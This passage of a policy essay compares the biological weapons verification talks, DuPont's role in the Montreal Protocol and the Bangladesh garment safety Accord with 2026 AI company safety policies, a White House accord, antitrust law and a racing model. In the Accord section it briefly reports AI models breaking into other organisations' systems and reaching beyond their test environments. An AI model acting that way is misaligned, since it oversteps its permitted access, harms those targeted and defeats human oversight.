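Rosenberg accuses officials of hiding their own concerns behind the companies. She was campaigning for the protocol, but much of the evidence supports her. In September 2000 Mahley told Congress that inspections under the chemical treaty had shown that secrets could be protected, and that the effect on American plants "should be manageable". The companies' objections were already well known by then, and he said the opposite after an administration more sceptical of arms treaties had taken office. In Europe, drug companies that often belonged to the same multinational groups as American ones cooperated with governments that supported the protocol. Other countries also reported 12 trial visits and concluded each time that companies could keep their secrets. Most of those governments wanted a protocol, so their results are not neutral, but the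 United States could have tested its own fears and did not. It reported no trial visits, although the 1999 law had called for them.

The Pentagon and the CIA also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that they had been running secret biodefence projects, including a small germ factory made from commercially available equipment to see how easily terrorists could build one. Government secrecy had also been an issue in the chemical talks. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, American negotiators often stressed company secrets, although protecting military and intelligence sites was a much greater problem.

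The government would probably have rejected the protocol even without the drug companies' objections, but the companies made that decision easier. Their demands helped to remove sampling from the visits and exempt most drug plants, so critics could more easily call the protocol useless. Chemical companies had lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, which gave senators a reason to fight for it. The drug companies gave them no such reason to fight for the protocol.

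### Why chemical plants were easier to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe offer a more general explanation, which extends the trade-off between transparency and security to civilian industry. In their account, the prospects for an agreement depend on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, only close inspection will catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors will also see much that is unrelated to the agreement. Where both are true, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which agreements fail. Of the 24 weapons technologies they studied, they put five there for at least part of their history, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they found there, and they regard it as badly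 flawed because it could not be verified.

But chemicals and modern biotechnology get the same scores. Sarin and a common industrial chemical can both be clear, odourless liquids, and a fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon. Chemical and biological weapons have both belonged to small specialised military units, while both industries supply much of the economy. The scores therefore cannot explain why governments accepted inspections of the chemical industry but not of biotechnology.

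In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to the value of the companies' secrets. By the 1990s the chemical industry was mature, and competitors had little to learn from seeing a plant. Biotechnology companies were still racing to make discoveries, and their value depended on keeping those discoveries private. Mahley's statement adds that the ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, whereas almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be diverted to weapons work.

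Vaynman and Volpe convincingly explain why the companies behaved differently, but they give too little weight to the government's motives. They count defensive research mostly as a civilian use of biotechnology, so they attribute some of the Pentagon's and the CIA's secrecy to commercial interests.

### Attempts to verify the biological ban since 2001

After the rejection, the parties met every year to discuss the convention but not to negotiate, and verification rarely came up, according to the Arms Control Association's *Verification and the BWC*. In 2006 they created a small support unit, which has no power to inspect.

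CSIS reported that one group of industry scientists had challenged the view that inspections must compromise trade or defence secrets. The institute then brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections. Their work suggests that not everyone in the industry shared the objections trade associations raised in the 1990s.

In December 2022 the parties took up verification again, as one topic for a new working group on strengthening the convention. The group could recommend legally binding measures, but only by consensus, and by September 2025 it had not agreed on a verification system. That month President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. Software could compare a government's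 declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images, which might reduce the number of visits companies had to accept. But if the comparison raised suspicions, inspectors would still have to enter the plant. The convention allows a government to complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block an investigation.

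## Rival firms that accepted binding rules: CFC producers and clothing brands

The American chemical company DuPont opposed limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which it sold as Freon, for more than a decade, but in 1986 it asked governments to limit them worldwide by treaty. In 2013, after a factory building in Bangladesh collapsed, competing clothing brands signed a safety contract that trade unions can enforce against them. Neither case involves weapons, but in both, companies competing for the same customers accepted rules they could not drop at will.

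### DuPont and the aerosol ban

CFCs are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

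DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, but argued that the evidence was still too weak to justify limits.

Consumers turned against CFC sprays before regulators restricted them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, gave up CFC sprays, and other companies followed. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. Most European governments did not, so DuPont's rivals there, such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France, kept selling to spray makers. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) reports an estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market. These producers also had idle plants, and for more than ten years they could not raise prices faster than inflation. Smith (1998) puts DuPont's loss at a third of its CFC business.

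In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting the other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped to organise a lobby against the plan, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and argued that any further controls should be international. This demand was convenient because no treaty was in sight. Public interest had faded, and the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little desire for new rules. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes because it expected them to cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would pay that while CFCs were legal.

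### Why DuPont asked for a treaty

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about its cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing ozone forecasts for the company. CFC production was growing again, and nearly every scenario they tested led to significant ozone loss if the growth continued. The company's review concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

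The Alliance announced the change of policy first, and DuPont followed in September 1986. DuPont said it still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels but thought it "prudent to limit world-wide emissions" while research continued. It called for a treaty partly because limits raised "significant trade and economic equity questions".

Those questions went back to the aerosol ban. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. An environmental group had also sued the EPA, and a court had ordered it to publish a proposed decision on further domestic rules by 1 December 1987. The White House papers in the Reagan Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy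 Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) describe the order. One treaty aim they list is to "avoid disadvantages to U.S. industry" from acting alone.

In the race dilemma, American producers had already spent eight years in the worst outcome in the table, restrained while their rivals raced. If new American rules were coming anyway, DuPont's only remaining choice was whether its foreign rivals would face limits too.

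DuPont officials preferred a 20- to 30-year transition away from CFCs, while the EPA was pushing for ten years. DuPont supported the treaty's weaker cuts because the alternative was stricter American rules. Its support also depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

### The Montreal Protocol and trade with outsiders

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by mid-1999, the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported, while developing countries could wait ten years. When the EPA proposed American rules to carry out the treaty, Fay was glad that the agency had "stuck closely to the international accord", according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting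 Chemicals*. He said the key was for the United States to ensure that many other countries joined.

A country that stayed out could have attracted CFC factories and supplied everyone else. The original text of the Protocol's trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, was meant to prevent this:

- Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, which came in January 1989.
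- Developing countries that joined could not export CFCs to non-parties from 1993.
- Parties were to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and stop importing those products from non-parties.
- Within five years they had to decide whether it was feasible to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent.

A non-party could escape the import bans if the parties agreed that it was meeting the treaty's limits anyway.

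Industrial countries could still export to non-parties at first, but from 1993 those exports no longer helped them meet their consumption limits. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that the treaty defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country with a limit of 80 units makes 100 and exports 20 to a non-party. Its consumption counted as 80 before 1993 but as 100 from then on, so it had to cut production, find another buyer or persuade the importing country to join the treaty. A later amendment banned all exports of these CFCs to non-parties from 1993, according to UNEP.

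Trade bans of this kind can change the incentive to join. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) argues that with sanctions on outsiders, each country prefers to take part if enough others do. As an invented example, suppose a country loses 10 by joining, and loses 1 by staying out for every member that refuses to trade with it. It then does better to join once more than ten others have joined, but not when there are only three members, so the bans work only if large markets join early. The United States, Japan and the European Communities all signed on the day the treaty was adopted.

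By 1997 the treaty had 163 parties. The trade bans were not the only reason countries joined, because developing countries also had their ten-year delay and, from 1990, the promise of a fund to help pay for the change. The bans helped producers such as DuPont more directly, because a rival could no longer move its factories to a non-party and sell CFCs back to its old customers.

### From a cap to a phase-out

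On the day the treaty was adopted, a DuPont spokeswoman said the cuts it imposed were unnecessary because CFCs posed "no imminent hazard". On 22 February 1988, three US senators reminded the company of its promise from the 1970s. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic reductions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

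An international panel of scientists reported in mid-March that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended ending almost all CFC production, and senior management agreed within a week. On 24 March, twenty days after Heckert's letter, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

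The announcement was a voluntary commitment with no end date, and DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995. The company said that governments and customers had asked it to continue, and that it had cut production for sale by 75 per cent since 1986. Governments set the binding deadlines. In 1990 the treaty's parties agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to the end of 1995.

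### Which explanation fits the dates

DuPont credited science for its 1988 reversal on CFCs. That explanation fits the timing well, since the company changed its position within days of a scientific panel's new findings. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Even if this is true, it is weak evidence that money played no part, because DuPont had already decided in 1986 to pursue substitutes. Its executives also knew that the panel's findings would bring faster regulation. One vice-president, worried that a rival might announce first, wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit.

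Scientific evidence explains less about DuPont's position in 1986. The cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute, and in September of that year DuPont said twenty years of measurements had shown no lasting change in global ozone. European producers had access to the same studies but accepted only limits that allowed some growth. One difference was that DuPont expected strict rules in the United States.

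Patent data count against another common explanation, that DuPont already had substitutes to sell. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes, and found few patents before 1987 and a gradual climb afterwards. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents would have spiked once the treaty was signed, as each company rushed to file before a competitor did.

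Dugoua also compared the substitutes with industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent relative to those chemicals after the treaty, but by only 135 per cent under a second method, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The treaty may not have caused all of it, since the evidence against CFCs grew stronger in 1988, a year before the increase became statistically significant. The patents are still good evidence that the substitutes were not ready when the treaty was signed.

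DuPont had spent $15 million looking for alternatives by September 1987, according to its spokeswoman. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) reports that the company committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that, as of March 1988, a promising replacement for an electronics solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont thought replacements for the main refrigerants were at least five years away.

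In 1986 DuPont had a good chance of winning the new market for CFC substitutes. Chemists had known the likely molecules for decades, but making them cheaply and safely on a large scale took research and capital that few companies had. CFCs were a mature product with thin margins and brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price. Customers would pay that only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere.

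DuPont's fear of American-only rules fits the dates best. It explains why the company asked for international controls as early as 1980, why it dropped its opposition to controls when domestic rules seemed likely again, and why it cared so much about European producers. The hope of selling substitutes made the change attractive, but DuPont had held that hope since the 1970s without changing its position. The two motives are hard to separate completely because a worldwide treaty served both.

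### Clothing brands after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka that housed several factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The brands included Inditex (owner of Zara), H&M and Fast Retailing (owner of Uniqlo), the world's three biggest fashion retailers by revenue in 2021, according to *World's Biggest Brands Back International Accord for Worker Safety*.

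The Accord is a contract under which inspectors check the brands' supplier factories for hazards and the factories must fix them. Workers receive safety training and can complain through a channel their employer does not control. If a brand breaks the contract, the unions can take it to binding arbitration. Unions have brought such cases, which ended in settlements.

Giving the unions this power made the contract much stronger than a promise among competitors. A brand has little reason to sue a rival over unsafe factories, since it would pay the legal costs and might be sued next. Unions represent the factory workers and do not compete for the brands' customers.

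Many North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign the Accord and set up a weaker scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance also inspected factories, but unions were not parties to it and could not take a retailer to arbitration. It has since closed, while the Accord's signatories replaced their agreement with new ones in 2018, 2021 and 2023. The Accord's longer life does not show that it made factories safer than the Alliance did, but it matters because factories need inspections for as long as people work in them.

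Brands had to decide at each renewal whether to stay. The 2021 agreement, which allowed the scheme to expand beyond Bangladesh, was reached only six days before it took effect, after a campaign by labour activists (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety*, 2021). It started with 77 brands and later reached 200. The current International Accord took effect in November 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension of three more. By September 2026 it had 300 signatories, the most so far, according to the International Accord. They buy goods worth about $26 billion a year from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which employ over 3.4 million workers.

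Separate agreements apply the rules in each country. The Pakistan agreement began in 2023, and more than 100 brands had signed its renewal when it took effect in January 2026. Four brands that buy there, including Hugo Boss and LPP, indicated that they would not sign. IndustriALL called this "completely unacceptable", but a contract gives unions no claim against a company that refuses to sign it. Companies that don't sign may even benefit if they buy from factories that other brands' inspectors have made safer.

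### What made the limits bearable

Both groups of firms wanted their rivals to be bound by the rules, but to different degrees. DuPont wanted a treaty that covered every major producer, because a CFC from one company is interchangeable with the same CFC from another. Clothing brands accepted the Accord although large competitors stayed out. Safety repairs add little to the price of a shirt, and customers do not choose brands on price alone.

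The cost of the CFC limits was also modest and fairly easy to estimate. The industry expected a freeze to cost the United States about $180 million a year in the mid-1990s. Goods and services that relied on CFCs were worth $28 billion a year, so the expected cost was less than 1 per cent of their value, spread over many buyers. Companies often overestimate such costs. According to the OECD, case studies found that many American industries gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than they had predicted.

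Public alarm made both agreements possible, but it does not last. After the aerosol ban, interest in ozone faded and the EPA's 1980 proposal was not adopted. The Montreal Protocol followed the alarm of 1985 to 1987 and set legally binding limits, which its parties could later tighten without each producer's consent. The Accord depends on brands agreeing to a new contract every few years, so unions and campaigners have to keep pressuring them.

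These cases are a poor guide to a race in which the winner gains a lasting advantage. Fire exits and sound columns do not decide which brand dominates the clothing market. DuPont gave up a product with thin margins and expected to lead the market that replaced it. The producers also kept competing after the treaty. Thirteen of them began pooling safety tests on the substitutes, while DuPont and ICI raced to be the first to sell a new refrigerant, HFC-134a.

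DuPont was less willing to accept limits on HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone. It had planned to use them to meet as much as 40 per cent of future CFC demand. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont told Congress that it could not replace CFCs in time without them and that even the threat of regulation would discourage investment. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990, and by 1991 DuPont had accepted that the most damaging ones needed regulation. An AI company asked to stop short of a capability it expects to dominate would have at least as much reason to resist.

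## AI companies and binding limits on one another

As of early December 2026, no leading AI company has announced a contract with a rival that limits what either may build. The companies have made voluntary promises, which they can revise, and some have asked for laws that would bind their competitors too. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called for slower development, and chatbot subscribers sued both companies over it.

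### The White House Accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The text asks companies that train or deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control:

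1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people.

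The wording on break-ins follows several incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments.

The Accord covers procedures but does not limit model capabilities or how soon a company may build its next model. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he wants to keep the American lead over China. Business Standard points out that the Accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The signatories promised to meet regularly to write shared standards, and according to the text quoted by IANS, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

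Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the approach corporate "self-policing". Under the Bangladesh safety contract, unions can take a clothing brand to arbitration, but the Accord gives nobody a comparable right against Google or Meta.

Several executives came to the White House but did not sign. Hindustan Times lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon both develop their own AI models. No Chinese company signed either.

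The signatories met US administration officials on 3 December and accepted deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced how it will implement the controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will not easily be able to tell whether the auditor saw enough information.

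OpenAI had already acted on the third layer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) deep access to its internal models and systems, and linked this to the Accord. The Accord's effect is hard to isolate, because OpenAI had used outside evaluators for years and California had sued it the same week, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control".

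### Safety policies with a clause about rivals

The leading companies also publish safety policies of their own. Two of these policies spell out what happens if a competitor is less careful.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. In April 2025 the company added a clause on "marginal risk", which covers cases where another developer builds or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards in that area, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share supporting information.

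OpenAI argues that its own safeguards achieve less once a rival's unprotected model has exposed the world to the danger. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework attacked this clause, among other points. The conditions stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level. But if the rival has no safeguards, even weak ones would be "more protective", and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

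The April 2025 framework has also lagged behind OpenAI's models. When OpenAI published it, the company expected to update it before any model reached "Critical" capability, the highest level. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity, and still applied the April 2025 framework.

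Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. The company now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

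Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy reflects the race dilemma. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The employee who led the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had easily given the mistaken impression that Anthropic would pause unilaterally under some conditions, and that the company was responsible for this.

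An appendix to the current version, in force since 8 July 2026, sets out what Anthropic will do in light of its rivals' behaviour.

| Situation | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A rival builds a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards in that area, on conditions | Makes no promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations |
| All leading rivals can show strong safeguards | No special rule | Will match or exceed them, and delay its work until it can |
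| The company is clearly ahead | No special rule | Will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| One rival has a better safeguard that costs no more to adopt | No special rule | Will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. The definition rests on a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which the company announced it had met in a securities filing on 10 November 2026. The promises could therefore now take effect, but they are hard to trigger. Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is safe, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to judge this. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race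 among secretive companies, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in April it added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). But competitors cannot rely on Anthropic to pause just because it has the right to.

### Laws that would bind every company

A law can bind a company's competitors without their consent, which is what DuPont wanted from an ozone treaty. OpenAI now wants something similar. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that faster AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress for mandatory safety rules covering the few laboratories with the most capable models. Until Congress acts, OpenAI is supporting state laws, including four more California bills, two of which concern the independence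 and quality of outside AI assessors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four, and Lehane attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

Lehane wants to exempt start-ups and developers far from the frontier, so the costs would fall on OpenAI and its closest rivals. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI is asking for rules that only large companies can afford. He also hopes that the states' rules will converge into a national standard, which would be cheaper to follow than fifty sets of rules.

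General support for a law is weak evidence of how strict a law Anthropic would accept, and the company's own draft bill is a better test. Politico published the draft on 16 October, while Anthropic was circulating it confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

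The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's published recommendations instead put the burden of proof on the developer, which must make a strong argument that its system is safe, and outside bodies decide whether the argument is good enough. The draft may have reflected what Anthropic thought Congress would pass, but it asked less of Anthropic than the company recommends for the industry.

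Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that surpasses people and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for conditional limits instead. On 30 November, Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that could rise as safety methods improve. The companies and the bill's sponsors are closest on AI that builds better AI without human direction. Lehane wrote that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely", and in November Casar named a ban on it as a priority for the next Congress, according to *Reason*, a libertarian magazine.

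The European Union's AI Act already imposes binding duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese company.

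Meta must still follow the Act even though it refused the code. The Act applies to foreign companies that want access to Europe's large market, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules affected countries that had not joined it. The Act can also change what companies do outside Europe. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single document explaining how its practices fit both California's law and the European code. Meta turned down the code, which regulators can use to judge a company, and a year later signed the Accord, which nobody can enforce, while Microsoft signed the code but not the Accord.

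### Slowing down if others do

In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing AI development, warning that it could outpace researchers' ability to understand and control the systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and backed letting outside evaluators examine the companies' systems, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Altman added that OpenAI would not wait for Congress and that pacing does not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, wrote that the major laboratories rarely agree on something so critical, but that other forces still push for speed.

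On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal, that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such limits need a unit of measurement, like the tons used in the Washington Naval Treaty. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and began to publish its own progress on that measure.

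A limit on perplexity would be harder to enforce than a limit on tonnage. A model's score depends on which text the testers choose, and a developer can improve it by training on similar text. Perplexity also does not capture much of what a model gains later, when developers train it by trial and error on tasks or connect it to tools. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, but each test added to the agreement gives the parties more to dispute.

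So far each company has described what it would do or what everyone should do. OpenAI has said it will build industry standards "with or without government support". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company also sees international standards as a way to solve collective-action problems, in which each party waits for the others to go first.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could talk about safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes Musk's xAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*,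 2026).

### How a safety pact can break competition law

The same slowdown can be legal or illegal in the United States, depending on how the companies arrive at it. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements among competitors, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal without weighing their effects. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Anyone overcharged or otherwise injured because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times the damages.

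If three AI companies signed a contract not to train a model above a certain size until each had passed a safety test, a court could treat the contract as a joint safety standard, which is often lawful. It could also treat it as an agreement among competitors to withhold a better product.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court would reject an AI company's argument that competition makes AI dangerous for the same reason.

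Competition authorities have also pursued agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler, which had reported the cartel, was not fined. An AI pact would aim to make products safer, whereas those companies colluded to make theirs dirtier than they could have been. That difference would help the AI companies if a court weighed the pact's harms and benefits, but much less if the court classed it as simply an agreement to cut output.

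A company that decides on its own to slow down breaks no antitrust rule, even if it is watching its rivals and hopes they will follow. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself show an agreement. The subscribers therefore have to show that Amodei and Altman did more than express similar opinions in public. Pledging "we will slow down if you do" carries more legal risk than saying "we are slowing down", because it invites a reply, but the conditional pledge is the one that would help solve the race dilemma.

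Lobbying for a law is much safer than signing a contract. In a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court held that competitors may jointly seek legislation, even if they want it to hurt a rival. This gives AI companies a legal reason to ask for a statute before they try a contract. Informal government approval does not offer the same protection. In 1940 the Court ruled that officials' knowledge and approval did not make oil companies' scheme to prop up prices legal. The Accord's signatories should therefore be careful about what they agree to at their regular meetings.

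Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business lobby and its panel is not a random sample, but there is good reason to be wary of an exemption, because one broad enough to cover a real slowdown could also shelter an agreement to keep prices up or newcomers out. Guidance, however, does not protect companies from private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, who can sue even if the Justice Department has said it does not intend to.

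American law already has a narrower tool in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements among competitors that serve national defence. Companies that act within such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Using it to slow AI development would require an administration that wanted a slowdown, which Trump's does not.

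### A model of racing to build powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much safety competing AI teams will sacrifice to finish first. Each team has a random skill level, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, and everyone gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster).

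Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it with safety just below *s* − *g*, and would then expect a payoff of about *s* − *g*. If the rival holds back it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking pays when

*s* − *g* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which is the same as *s* > *g* / *e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *g* / *e*, its gap divided by the enmity. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, its AI is safe only 30 per cent of the time. Halving the enmity raises that to 60 per cent. A leader whose gap is at least as large as *e* can take every precaution.

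The next table averages over all possible skill levels, with the maximum skill set at 1. At that setting, the most skilled team possible, taking full precautions, would tie with the least skilled team taking none.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
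| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. It is also more likely when teams know their own skill than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak will compensate by taking fewer precautions. They conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. The table only partly supports this, since at half enmity teams that know every team's skill are safer than teams that know only their own. The risk does rise with knowledge if skill matters much more than cutting corners. With the maximum skill raised to 4, two teams and full enmity, the risk is about 8 per cent when each team knows only its own skill and 23 per cent when both teams know each other's.

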